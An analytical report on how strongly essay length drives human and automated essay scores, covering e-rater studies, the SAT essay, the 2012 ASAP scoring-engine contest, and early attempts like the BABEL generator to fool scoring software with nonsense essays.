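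The committees' weights had a surprising effect on how closely the scores followed length:

| Scorer | Weight on word count | Weight on organisation and development | Correlation with word count, informative question | Correlation with word count, persuasive question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reader | – | – | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| E-rater 2.1, usual weights | 30% | 14% and 9% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| E-rater 2.1, first committee | 19% | 24% and 29% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
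| E-rater 2.1, second committee | 2% | 29% on both | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The first committee cut the weight on word count by more than a third, yet the scores became more dependent on length. Ben-Simon and Bennett attribute this to the extra weight on organisation and development, which they say "largely duplicate" essay length, so the weight that members added to reward structure largely rewarded length. Even the second committee's version, with almost no weight on word count, produced scores that were more closely related to length than the human reader's scores were.

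Part of the gap between e-rater and the reader arises because random error in a single reader's marks weakens their correlation with anything. Dividing by the square root of the correlation between two readers corrects for this and raises the readers' correlations with essay length to about 0.65 and 0.71. E-rater's correlation with its usual weights is still well above these, so its scores favored longer essays more strongly than the readers' did.

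It is less clear that this made the scores worse. Some of the same students had written two other essays for the main NAEP assessment, marked by different readers, which gave Ben-Simon and Bennett an independent measure of their writing:

| Scorer | Correlation with NAEP writing, informative question | Correlation with NAEP writing, persuasive question |
|---|---|---|
| One human reader | 0.52 | 0.56 |
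| E-rater 2.1, usual weights | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| E-rater 2.1, first committee | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| E-rater 2.1, second committee | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The version that depended least on length was no better at predicting how well students wrote on another occasion, and on the informative question it was worse. Length may therefore reflect writing ability. However, the main NAEP essays were also school test essays marked by people. If those readers favoured length too, a program that gave weight to length would predict their scores better because it shared their bias.

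Attali and Burstein's strongest evidence for version 2 also doesn't rule out length as an explanation. They found nearly 2,000 students who had each written two essays for Criterion. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average of two readers' marks correlated at 0.58. After a correction for unreliability, e-rater's scores and human marks correlated at 0.97 across different essays, which they took to mean that the two measure nearly the same thing. But if students who write a lot on one question also write a lot on the next, and readers reward them both times, length alone could produce much of that agreement. Attali and Burstein give no equivalent figure for a grader that uses only length.

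Ben-Simon and Bennett also examined essays on which readers and the committee-weighted versions of e-rater disagreed by two points or more. Committee members saw both scores without knowing which was which, and either chose one or gave their own. In three of the four sets of 60 essays, their scores correlated much more strongly with the reader's (0.80 to 0.86) than with e-rater's (0.28 to 0.52). In the fourth set, the difference was too small to be conclusive. When members gave reasons, roughly 70% or more concerned content and organisation. They often complained of thin development and irrelevant detail, and some of the essays that e-rater had scored higher than the reader merely restated the question.

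Those restatements might not have been accepted in a real test. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005), an earlier report on the same research, mentions that e-rater had routines to flag responses that repeat the question, but that the study ignored the flags. The features themselves did little to guard against such responses.

### Separate marks for separate qualities

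One possible remedy is to have people mark each quality separately and fit the software to those marks. Lee and colleagues, who also worked for ETS, tested whether readers could supply marks distinct enough to use this way. They used 930 essays on two TOEFL questions, one about whether history and literature matter more than science and mathematics, the other about children who spend a lot of time on sport. Each essay already had an overall mark from two readers. New readers then marked the essays for development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and usage, and mechanics, giving each essay two marks per trait.

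The six traits were closely related to one another and to the overall mark, and all of them were related to length. The overall mark correlated with word count at 0.89 on the first question and 0.90 on the second. Development correlated at 0.88 on both. Mechanics, which includes spelling and punctuation, had the weakest correlation with length, at 0.60 and 0.67.

Lee and colleagues then calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of marks would agree among essays of the same length. They removed the effect of both word count and its square:

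| Pair of marks | Correlation, first and second question | With length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.39, 0.25 |
| Development and vocabulary | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.35, 0.25 |
| Sentence variety and grammar | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| Overall mark and development | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Overall mark and vocabulary | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.44 |
| Overall mark and grammar | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.47, 0.55 |

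Most of the agreement between trait marks disappears when essay length is held constant. The main exception is the agreement between sentence variety and grammar, which readers evidently judged similarly whatever the essay's length. With length held constant, vocabulary and grammar also predicted the overall mark better than development did.

The raw correlations are higher than they would be for an ordinary group of test takers. More than half of the essays came from a sample with equal numbers at every score from 2 to 6, plus a few at 1. Very good and very bad essays were therefore more common than usual, and a wider spread of quality raises correlations. This is one reason not to compare the 0.89 directly with the 0.62 that Kobrin and colleagues found on the SAT.

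A halo effect within one reader can't explain the whole pattern. For 400 of the 465 essays on each question, one group of readers marked development and organisation, and a different group marked the other four traits. Yet development and vocabulary correlated at over 0.8. Either both groups were responding to length, or students who could write more in 30 minutes also had better vocabulary and developed their points more fully. Lee and colleagues attributed the high correlations largely to the effect of length on scoring, but their method cannot rule out the second explanation, because holding length constant also removes any real ability associated with it.

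The results also make e-rater's development feature seem less odd. Word count alone accounts for 77% of the variance in the development marks of trained readers who had a detailed rubric for that one trait. Software fitted to those marks would learn to reward length almost as readily as software fitted to overall marks. The separate marks also gave little information about most individual students. By Lee and colleagues' test, only 61 of the 465 writers on the first question and 51 on the second had a clearly uneven profile across the six traits.

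## Length and human scores on the SAT essay, 2005 to 2012

Only human readers scored the SAT essay, so any reward for length came from them. Les Perelman, then one of MIT's directors of undergraduate writing, began to suspect such a reward in March 2005, the month of the first test. At a writing conference, he said that longer essays seemed to score higher regardless of content, and a College Board representative told him he was jumping to conclusions. Perelman then counted the words in the sample essays from the session and entered the counts in a spreadsheet.

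### Fifty-four sample essays

Winerip (2005), in the New York Times article *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, reports that over the following weeks Perelman studied every marked SAT essay that the College Board had made public: 15 in a book for high schools, 23 on the College Board's website and 16 among the anchor essays used to train readers. The shortest, at around 100 words, had the lowest mark of 1. The longest, at about 400, had a 6, and in between the marks rose almost in step with the word count. Perelman said that anyone who marked the essays by length without reading them would "be right over 90 percent of the time".

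When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman correctly guessed its score from its bulk and shape. Salon's *Testing, testing* reports that he correctly guessed the scores of ten out of ten essays this way.

Perelman thought the test taught bad habits more generally. In *New SAT*, in the Los Angeles Times, he complained that the scoring guide told readers to overlook factual errors, and that one essay with a perfect 6 dated the attack on Fort Sumter to late 1862 instead of early 1861. He told Winerip that students should write as much as possible and include lots of facts, even invented ones. A junior in Oregon told Salon that she and her friends heard about the "MIT study" on the way to the May test, so they all tried to write as much as they could.

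### Three claims about 90%

Perelman's 90% figure was a rate of correct predictions. In the Connecticut Public radio interview *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay*, he also called the correlation between essay length and score the highest he had ever seen in test data, without giving its value. Kobrin and colleagues quoted the 90% figure and replied that the correlation was much lower than critics had claimed, although the remarks they quoted did not include a correlation.

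A correlation of 0.9, 90% of variance explained and 90% correct predictions are different claims. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81%. The rate of correct predictions also depends on how the marks are distributed and what counts as correct. The table gives rough equivalents.

| Claim | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
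| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Length explains 90% of the variance | 0.95 | 90% |
| Length gives exactly the right mark 90% of the time | about 0.98 | about 97% |
| Length comes within one point 90% of the time | about 0.85 | about 73% |

The last two rows assume that each of the six marks has the same number of essays, that average length rises evenly from one mark to the next, and that lengths follow a bell curve around each average. The grader picks the mark whose average length is closest to the essay's. Perelman's claim is the strongest of these if he meant exact marks, as his guesses ("That's a 4") suggest, and the weakest if he counted a miss of one point as right.

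Either way, he was describing essays that the College Board had picked as illustrations. The many real essays on which readers hesitate between a 3 and a 4 make poor illustrations of either score. College Board officials told Winerip that readers did reward good short essays, but admitted that the organisation had made a mistake in not releasing any, and promised to change that. Chiara Coletti, a College Board vice president, told Salon that short essays that accomplish a lot exist but are rare.

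The 16 anchor essays could also have affected the scoring. If the good ones were all long, readers may have learned from them to expect length. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) mention a proposal to counter this by training readers on essays of varied length at every mark. They also cite two comparisons in which experienced readers' marks followed length slightly more closely than novices' did, so it isn't clear that training usually helps.

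### The College Board's count

Kobrin and colleagues drew 2,820 essays, written in answer to six questions, from the first three SAT sittings, in March, May and June 2005. They sampled by ethnicity and first language, taking extra essays from several groups to get a reliable average for each. Temporary staff counted the words and paragraphs in each essay, and noted whether it reached the second page and whether the student wrote in the first person. A second person recounted about a tenth of them. The two word counts were within two words of each other for 77% of the recounted essays and within 50 words for 94%, so counting errors may have lowered the correlations slightly.

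The average essay had 290 words, with a standard deviation of about 82. Word count had a correlation of 0.62 with total scores and explained 39% of their variance. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six questions and from 0.59 to 0.65 across groups of students by sex, ethnicity and first language. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

The other features added very little. Reaching the second page explained another 1.6% of the variance, writing in the first person 1.1%, and the number of paragraphs only 0.1%. Some students believed that reaching the second page would make an essay look long. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4 out of 12, and the others averaged 5.3. After an adjustment for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. Readers may have responded a little to how long an essay looked as well as to how many words it had, though errors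 in the word counts could also produce such a gap.

A correlation of 0.62 seems hard to square with what Perelman saw, but much of the difference comes from how the essays were chosen. Most SAT essays got middling scores. The standard deviation of the totals was 1.7 points, whereas a set with equal numbers at every mark from 1 to 6 (2 to 12 when doubled) has one of 3.4. Choosing essays by their marks changes the correlation from *r* to

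$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

where *k* is the new spread of marks divided by the old one. The formula assumes that the average length at each mark and the variation around it stay the same. With *r* = 0.62 and *k* = 2, the correlation rises to 0.85. So an evenly spread set of ordinary SAT essays would have shown a very strong relation even if nobody had picked clear cases or left out the good short ones.

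Kobrin and colleagues' figures imply that essays were about 60 words longer, on average, for each additional point from each reader. Perelman's samples show the same increase, from about 100 words to about 400 over five points, but their lengths varied far less at a given score. Among the real essays, lengths varied around the average for a given score by about 64 words, which is more than the difference between one score and the next. That variation would have to be about 20 words for length to predict the exact score 90% of the time.

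Kobrin and colleagues' predictions from word count had a typical error of 1.36 points on the 12-point scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, the predictions would fall within two points of the total score, or one point per reader, for about 86% of essays. That is close to Perelman's 90%, but predicting the average score for every essay would already come that close for about 76%. Word count would predict the exact total for only about 29% of essays.

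Kobrin and colleagues defended the relation by arguing that a student needs a certain number of words to develop a point of view, as the rubric requires. To show that an essay didn't have to be very long to do well, they cited one of 220 words that scored 11 and one of 329 words that scored 12. The first is a good example, but the second was longer than average, so it is weak evidence that short essays could get top scores. Their study could not show whether longer essays scored higher because they were better or because readers preferred length. They proposed an experiment that might, in which readers would score, in the usual way, essays on the same topic with the same examples that differed only in length.

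The SAT essay's correlation between length and score was typical. Kobrin and colleagues cite four studies from 1987 to 1994 with an average correlation in the 0.60s. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005), a short review for ETS, covered research on whether longer answers get better marks. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that most of the studies Powers reviewed found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, which would mean that length explained between 25% and 49% of the variance in scores. The SAT essay falls well within that range.

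Five years later, Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old student, repeated Perelman's exercise with real scores. He had taken the SAT twice and got a higher essay score the second time, for a longer essay that he thought was worse. ABC News' *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* (2010) describes how he asked fellow students at Stuyvesant High School in New York for their scores and the number of lines they had written. Among the 115 replies, longer essays almost always had higher scores. Beckman put the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance at 10⁻¹⁸.

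That probability is evidence that the relation was real, but it does not mean that the relation was nearly perfect. With 115 essays, a correlation of about 0.7 is enough to give a probability that small in a standard significance test. This correlation is a little higher than the one the College Board found, and it comes from self-reports at a single school. Perelman told ABC News that Beckman had confirmed his research, but Beckman's result confirmed only the direction of the relation, not the 90% figure.

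Beckman also tried to rule out the possibility that better students simply write more by comparing essays by the same student. Everyone in his sample who had taken the test more than once got an equal or higher score on their longer essay. However, ABC News does not say how many such students there were, and a student who writes more on a second attempt may also have improved with practice. The College Board replied that longer essays often make more nuanced and persuasive arguments.

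### Whether the time limit produces the effect

By 2012 Perelman had a broader explanation. In a chapter whose main target was scoring software, Perelman argued that length predicts marks so well because students have so little time. Nobody outside a test, he wrote, has to produce an essay in 25 minutes on a general topic they may never have thought about. He plotted the variance in marks that length explained against the time allowed, and found that it fell steeply:

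| Task | Variance explained by length | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed psychology coursework, limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

The last row comes from a 1990 study by Norton, which Perelman cited as further support. The other rows combine College Board reports, Beckman's data and essays Perelman collected from writing assessments at MIT. One of the College Board reports, *Factors in Performance on Brief, Impromptu Essay Examinations* by Bonner, Breland and Kubota, used essays from a 1990 English Composition Test.

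A plausible explanation is that how much a student writes in 25 minutes depends on how quickly they can think of something to say and put it into sentences, and students differ widely in this. Given three days, nearly everyone can write as much as the task needs, and the remaining differences in quality have little to do with length.

But the points on Perelman's curve differ in students, questions and readers as well as time. MIT students also probably vary less in writing ability than SAT takers, and a narrower range of ability usually lowers correlations. A student who writes a psychology essay has read about the subject, and the grade partly depends on knowing it. Perelman reasonably treated familiarity with the subject as another reason for the weaker relation, but this means the drop to 1.7% can't measure the effect of time.

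Word limits are an even bigger problem for the comparison. If everyone writes close to 1,250 words, length can't explain much of the variance in marks, because length hardly varies. The formula for selected samples can estimate this effect if *k* is the change in the spread of lengths. Suppose the SAT had set a word range that halved the spread but left readers' response to each extra word unchanged. The correlation would fall from 0.62 to 0.37, and the variance explained from 39% to about 13%. Cutting the spread to a quarter would bring the variance explained below 4%. A word limit could therefore produce a drop as large as the one Perelman attributed to time, even if the time limit stayed at 25 minutes.

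Perelman observed that teachers and employers normally specify a range of lengths, that nearly all the writing they get falls within it, and that longer papers within that range are usually no better than shorter ones. He also thought it unusual that timed impromptu tests specify no length. These observations support telling students how much to write, which a testing programme could do without giving them more time.

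English school exams with no set essay length offer a comparison. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* (2018) used a computer to estimate the word counts of 5,000 handwritten scripts from a GCSE English literature exam, usually taken at 16, in which students had 45 minutes for one essay. *How much do I need to write to get top marks at A level?* (2018), also from Cambridge Assessment, did the same with 5,010 scripts from an exam for 18-year-olds, who had two hours for two essays. The correlation between length and marks was 0.46 in the first exam and 0.47 in the second, so length accounted for about 21% and 22% of the variance in marks.

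These figures partly support Perelman, since they are well below the SAT's 39% and close to his estimate for one hour. However, the relation was no weaker when students had a third more time per essay. Both exams also covered literature that students had studied, so knowing the subject could explain the gap with the SAT just as well as time could. The A level figure is based on the total length of two essays and the total mark, which may make the correlation a little higher than it would be for one essay.

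In both exams, marks rose with length but then levelled off, beyond about 700 words at GCSE and around 1,300 words per essay at A level. Nearly every GCSE answer of fewer than 200 words failed. One A level student filled an 11-page booklet and four extension booklets and got an E, the lowest passing grade, while others got the top grade with two essays of just over three pages each. In exams like these, students have much more reason to add to a very short answer than to a long one.

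Testing the time argument properly requires giving the same people different amounts of time. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, Powers and Fowles (1997) had about 300 prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. Scores averaged 0.9 points higher on the 12-point scale with the extra 20 minutes, and readers agreed with each other equally well under both limits. The scores also correlated about as well with other evidence of writing ability under either limit. For example, the correlations with grades in courses that required writing were 0.30 and 0.32.

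If the shorter limit had turned the test into a measure of speed, those correlations should have been lower at 40 minutes. But 40 and 60 minutes are not far apart, and Powers and Fowles did not report how strongly length predicted scores under each limit, which is the figure Perelman's argument depends on. Duolingo compared five-minute and 20-minute tasks on its own English test. Test takers wrote only twice as much in 20 minutes as in five, and the scores were about equally reliable and agreed about equally well with other English tests. Neither study gives much reason to think a short limit makes scores less meaningful, at least within these ranges. Perelman may still be right about length, but his comparison mixes the effect of time with several other effects.

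### What became of the SAT essay

Winerip reports that the essay made up a quarter of the SAT writing score, and 49 multiple-choice questions on grammar and style made up the rest. Wayne Camara, the College Board's vice president for research, told him that the writing test's validity came from the multiple-choice part, and admitted that "You can't base a lot on one essay." In 2010, the College Board defended the writing section to ABC News by saying that it predicted college success better than any other section, but most of the section's score came from the multiple-choice questions.

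Perelman had suggested in 2005 that students should write two substantial essays over a day, with time to revise. On the radio he added that they should get readings in advance so they would have something to write about. In July 2012 he met David Coleman, the College Board's new head. In *Interview with Les Perelman*, he recalled being surprised that Coleman listened. He saw a slim chance of a new test that would ask students to draw on texts and examine the assumptions behind an argument.

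The College Board announced in 2014 that it would make the essay optional, and did so in 2016. It said that a single essay had added little to the test's ability to predict college performance, and that admission officers disagreed about the essay's value. The optional version doubled the time to 50 minutes and asked students to analyse how the author of a passage builds an argument, which met part of Perelman's criticism. In January 2021 the College Board announced that it would drop this version too after that June, except in some states that used it in school-day testing. It said that it wanted to reduce the demands on students, which the pandemic had made more urgent, and that students had other ways to show how well they wrote.

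Warnock, an English professor at Drexel University, credited Perelman with ending the compulsory essay. Perelman's campaign may well have helped, but the College Board did not cite the influence of length as a reason for either decision.

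## The 2012 contest of scoring engines and the word-count objection

In 2012, nine developers ran their scoring programs, or engines, on the same American school essays. The results became well-known evidence that software could score essays as well as people do. Perelman replied that the engines did this mostly by counting words.

The trial was part of the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. Two groups of states were designing new tests for the Common Core, a set of shared school standards, and hoped software would make marking faster and cheaper. Three states from each group supplied essays, according to Education Week (2012).

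### The prize and its eight essay sets

The first part of the project was a private demonstration. Education Week (2012) lists among the participants the owners of PEG, e-rater, IntelliMetric and the Intelligent Essay Assessor, along with the American Institutes for Research, Carnegie Mellon University, CTB/McGraw-Hill, MetaMetrics and Pacific Metrics.

The second part was a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning* (2012) reports that 140 contestants received about 2,300 essays in late April and had until the end of the month to match the expert graders as closely as possible. The best three would share $100,000. The contest essays later became the standard data for research on essay scoring, including research on neural models. Li and Ng (2024) complain that much recent work aims only to beat earlier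 models on a standard dataset.

The states supplied 22,029 essays in eight sets, one for each question. Developers could fit their engines to 60% of each set, and the published comparison used 4,343 of the remaining essays. Two readers had scored nearly every essay, so the organisers needed a single reference score for each essay, which they called the resolved score. The states provided these scores and had different ways of producing them.

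The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa between the two readers and between the reference score and the median of the nine engines. The figures come from Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), which first appeared in 2013.

| Set | Task | Reference score | Reader and reader | Median engine and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essay | Sum of two marks | 0.73 | 0.78 |
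| 2, ideas and style | Essay | First reader's mark | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | Essay | First reader's mark | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Paragraph about a text | Higher of two marks | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Paragraph about a text | Higher of two marks | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Paragraph about a text | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Paragraph about a text | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.76 |
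| 7 | Paragraph marked for writing | Sum of two marks | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Essay | Sum of two marks, with a third reader for 18% of essays | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Mark Shermis, an education dean at the University of Akron who had worked under Page, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, presented the results in April 2012. They concluded that the engines could produce "scores similar to human scores" on both questions about a text and traditional ones. The university went further in its press release and called the levels of accuracy "virtually identical".

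This description is fair for kappa but not for exact agreement. The nine kappas average 0.75 for the readers and 0.74 for the median engine, but the median engine's exact agreement was lower than the readers' on seven of the nine rows. On set 7, which was scored from 0 to 24, the readers gave the same score 28% of the time and the median engine matched the reference score only 12% of the time, even though its kappa was higher. Missing by one point on such a long scale rules out an exact match but hardly lowers weighted kappa.

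Shermis summarised both parts of the project in a 2014 article in *Assessing Writing*. He wrote that the engines did well on five of seven measures and came close to the readers on the other two, presumably exact agreement and unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements as equally bad. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), a critique of plans to use scoring software in Australia's national school tests, Perelman describes Shermis's article as more qualified than the conference paper, with a fairly long list of limitations.

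### The reference score

Perelman published his first reply in 2013 and a second, *When "the state of the art" is counting words*, in 2014. Both objected that Shermis and Hamner had judged people and software by different standards. Their study compared each human reader with the other reader, but each engine with the reference score.

In sets 3 to 6, the reference score was the higher of the two readers' marks. Perelman compares this to a hiring test in which one applicant knows her marks will be checked against the higher of two colleagues' marks, so she should choose the higher mark whenever she hesitates between two. An engine fitted to such scores also learns to favor the higher mark. The reference scores in these sets averaged 0.12 to 0.18 points above the readers' marks, and the engines' averages were mostly close to the reference averages.

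Perelman acknowledges that Shermis disputed the importance of this point in a later reply. The table gives Shermis some support. The median engine did better than the readers on sets 5 and 6 but worse on sets 3 and 4, although all four sets used the same rule. It also did better on sets 1, 7 and 8, where the reference was a sum.

However, the sums helped the engines too. Perelman thought they did not put the readers at a disadvantage, which is true of the average scores but not of the correlations. Some of each reader's random error cancels out when two marks are added, so a sum is easier to predict than a single mark. If two equally good readers correlate with each other at $\rho$, an engine that correlates with one of them at $r_{\text{one}}$ will correlate with their sum at

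$$r_{\text{sum}} = r_{\text{one}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

On set 1, the median engine correlated with the reference at 0.80, while the readers correlated with each other at 0.73. By the formula, the engine would have correlated with a single reader at about 0.74. The same correction lowers the engine's correlation from 0.78 to 0.72 on set 7, where the readers also had 0.72, and from 0.70 to 0.63 on set 8, where they had 0.61. So most of the engines' lead on these sets came from being compared with the reference, which is easier to match than a single reader, though they still did about as well as a second reader.

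Set 2 gives the cleanest comparison because its reference score was the first reader's mark, so the second reader and the engines had the same target. The second reader's kappa was 0.80 for ideas and style and 0.76 for grammar and spelling, while the best engine on each reached 0.74 and 0.69. This is Perelman's best evidence that people were more reliable than the engines, although it comes from one essay question.

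Perelman also complained that Shermis and Hamner had run no significance tests. Nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures of agreement gave 405 results, and some were bound to look good by luck. This is a reason to distrust claims about which engine did best on any one set, but it matters much less for the medians. Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that the criticisms mostly didn't add up and that his critics were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had not done a regression analysis, and said the large vendors had agreed to take part only if he didn't do one.

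According to Perelman, an exhaustive 2016 analysis by Bennett and Zhang of ETS, one of the competing companies, found that the engines had not matched the readers' reliability. Smarter Balanced, one of the two groups of states, had planned in 2010 to have software mark all the writing in its tests. By March 2013 it intended to have people mark 40% of the writing section, because the technology had improved more slowly than it had hoped.

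### Paragraphs marked for content

Many of the "essays" were very short. Average lengths in sets 3 to 7 ranged from 99 to 173 words, and only sets 1, 2 and 8 averaged more than 360. The organisers had also removed all paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them to judge an essay's structure.

Readers scored the answers in sets 3 to 6 on how well students understood a text. In set 6, students read about plans to let airships dock at the Empire State Building and described the obstacles the builders faced. The scoring notes listed acceptable answers, such as flammable gases and violent air currents. Perelman thought he could write a program that scored these answers well by looking for key phrases, even though he had last taken a programming class in 1967. He pointed out that such a program would not be assessing writing.

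Jaison Morgan, one of the project's managers, replied that the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays. Some of what it received was shorter than it wanted, but the states themselves classed these answers as essays. This explains why the team used the material, but it doesn't make the material a good test of essay scoring. Perelman was only partly right when he later listed sets 3 to 6 as the ones on which the engines performed best, because by kappa the engines trailed the readers on two of them.

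The short answers also weaken Perelman's argument about length. A student who names five obstacles to docking an airship will normally write more than a student who names two, and deserves a higher mark. In these sets, length could predict marks well even if nobody rewarded wordiness.

### Counting words

The 2013 critique did not mention how closely the engines' scores followed word count. The research team later released the test scores of seven of the nine vendors, which allowed Perelman to check. In 2014 he concluded that the engines gave length much more weight than the readers did. He wrote that the engines matched human scores "primarily by simply counting words" (quoted in The New Atlantis).

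Perelman's argument begins with the strong correlation between length and human scores in the contest data. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, put the average correlation across the eight sets at 0.70, compared with 0.59 in a public collection of TOEFL essays. Only set 8 had a rather low correlation, which Perelman attributed to noise from its wide range of scores, up to 60. A wide scale doesn't lower a correlation by itself, but the two readers agreed less on set 8 than on any other set, which would weaken the correlation.

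With a correlation of 0.70, a suitably rescaled length-only grader would get a kappa of about 0.70, not far below the median engine's 0.74. It would beat the weakest engine, from MetaMetrics, which averaged 0.63. That engine measured the general complexity of a text and, unlike the others, was not fitted to each question.

So Perelman was right that counting words could produce most of the agreement in the contest, but this doesn't show that the engines did little else. Length explained about 49% of the variance in the reference scores and the median engine explained about 56%, so the engines must have used at least some information that length lacks. That information could account for much more than seven percentage points if the engines relied less on length than a word counter would.

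Perelman's evidence that they relied on it heavily was that their scores followed length more closely than the readers' scores did. This is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a developer fits an engine by ordinary regression and includes length among its features. The engine's errors on the fitting sample will then be uncorrelated with length, and it follows that

$$r_{\text{length, engine}} = \frac{r_{\text{length, readers}}}{r_{\text{engine, readers}}}$$

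With a numerator of 0.70 and a denominator of 0.75, roughly the averages in the contest, the engine's scores would correlate with length at 0.93. Yet on average the engine would add exactly as many points for an extra hundred words as the readers did. Its scores follow length more closely because they leave out much of the variation in the readers' scores that had other causes, such as the quality of an argument or a reader's mood.

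The charge of overvaluing length is stronger when the developer stretches the scores to match the readers' spread, as ETS did with e-rater. In this example, stretching multiplies every difference between scores by 1/0.75, making the reward for each extra word a third larger than the readers' own. The contest engines were not all plain regressions with a word count, so these figures are only a guide to what Perelman would have seen. But they suggest that an engine can overvalue length without anyone intending it, because it can measure length but cannot measure many other qualities of an essay.

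### Ten essays and a word counter

Neither side's figures show what would happen if students tailored their essays to the scoring engine. In an invented example of this problem, a grader scores essays only by length, giving 1 for fewer than 100 words, 2 for 100 to 199, and so on up to 6 for 500 or more. It marks ten ordinary essays that a human reader has also marked.

| Essay | Words | Reader's mark | Length-only mark | Squared difference |
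|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 160 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 340 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 260 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 230 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 180 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| G | 430 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| H | 390 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| I | 540 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| J | 470 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, an average of 1.2 per essay. To find the average that chance would give, pair each of the reader's ten marks with each of the grader's ten marks. The average squared difference over these hundred pairs is 4.5. The constant in kappa's penalty weights cancels out, so

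$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1.2}{4.5} = 0.73$$

This is about what the readers and engines got in the contest. The grader is within one point of the reader on eight essays out of ten. It is badly wrong about the long, weak essay C and the short, good essay F, but most of the essays are unlike these two.

Now the student who wrote D pastes a second copy of the essay below the first. This increases its length from 260 words to 520, and the grader raises its mark from 3 to 6. A reader would still give it a 3 at most. The other nine essays and their marks are unchanged, so kappa calculated on those nine is still 0.73.

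If D stays in the calculation, kappa for all ten essays falls to 0.59, so a test with this many padded essays would reveal the problem. If only one essay in a thousand were padded and the other 999 followed the same pattern as the original ten, kappa would fall from 0.733 to 0.732, too little to reveal it, and the student would still have gained three points.

Suppose a second person marks the original ten essays and makes errors of the same size as the grader's, though for different reasons. Her kappa is also 0.73, but she notices the pasted copy and leaves D at 3. Kappa doesn't distinguish her from the word counter on ordinary essays, because length and quality usually rise together and either one predicts the reader's mark. Length and quality diverge only when somebody has lengthened an essay without improving it.

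The contest had the same limitation as Page's trial on the Praxis essays. Its 4,343 test essays came from state tests that people had already marked, and the students had no reason to tailor their writing to these engines.

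## Nonsense essays and the software built to detect them, 2012 to 2023

Perelman tailored an essay to e-rater, ETS's scoring engine. In April 2012, soon after Shermis and Hamner presented their results, the New York Times looked for companies that would let him try to fool their software, and only ETS agreed. Webley's TIME article *Think Computers Can Replace Humans as Test Graders?* describes Perelman's long, rambling essay about the high cost of college. It blamed greedy teaching assistants, who it said enjoyed private jets, holidays in the South Seas and starring roles in films. E-rater gave the essay the highest possible score.

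Perelman also found that long essays, paragraphs, sentences and words raised his scores, as did connectives such as "however" and "moreover". According to MIT News, he told the newspaper that e-rater "can be easily gamed" and would push teachers to dumb down their writing lessons.

The essay's incoherence makes its top score harder to excuse than its false claims do. None of e-rater's features checked facts, and the SAT's human readers were also told to overlook factual errors. But Perelman was a professional who had studied the program, so his essay, like the repeated paragraphs of 2001, showed only what an expert could do.

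### The BABEL generator

Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that defenders of scoring software kept arguing that experts could fool it but students could not. He decided to test the claim with a computer program, which would be less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weekly meetings. One of the undergraduates, Milo Beckman, had collected his schoolmates' SAT scores four years earlier.

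The user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL returns an essay of about 500 words that is mostly grammatical but meaningless. The team has not described the method in detail. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) traces it to the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar, or set of rules for building sentences. The published samples suggest that BABEL fills gaps in stock sentences with the keywords, their synonyms and long, rare words, because the same sentence frames recur. In one frame, "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" is followed by a few adjectives. In another, a topic lies in the realm of one academic field and the study of a second.

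Perelman's essay generator cannot identify which sense of a keyword the user means. *Computerized Grading* (Cody, 2014) reprints an essay that Perelman generated during a radio interview, when the host suggested the "Fair Elections Act" as a topic. The essay begins with the words "Fun fair", which use the wrong sense of "fair".

The team based the design largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater V.2. Correct spelling and mostly grammatical sentence frames keep the error rates low. The strange vocabulary raises the scores for word length and rarity, which e-rater calculated without regard to meaning. Paragraphs with transition words look like the parts of an organised essay, and the keywords presumably help with the topical features.

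Perelman's team tried BABEL on every engine they could get access to, and all four gave it high scores:

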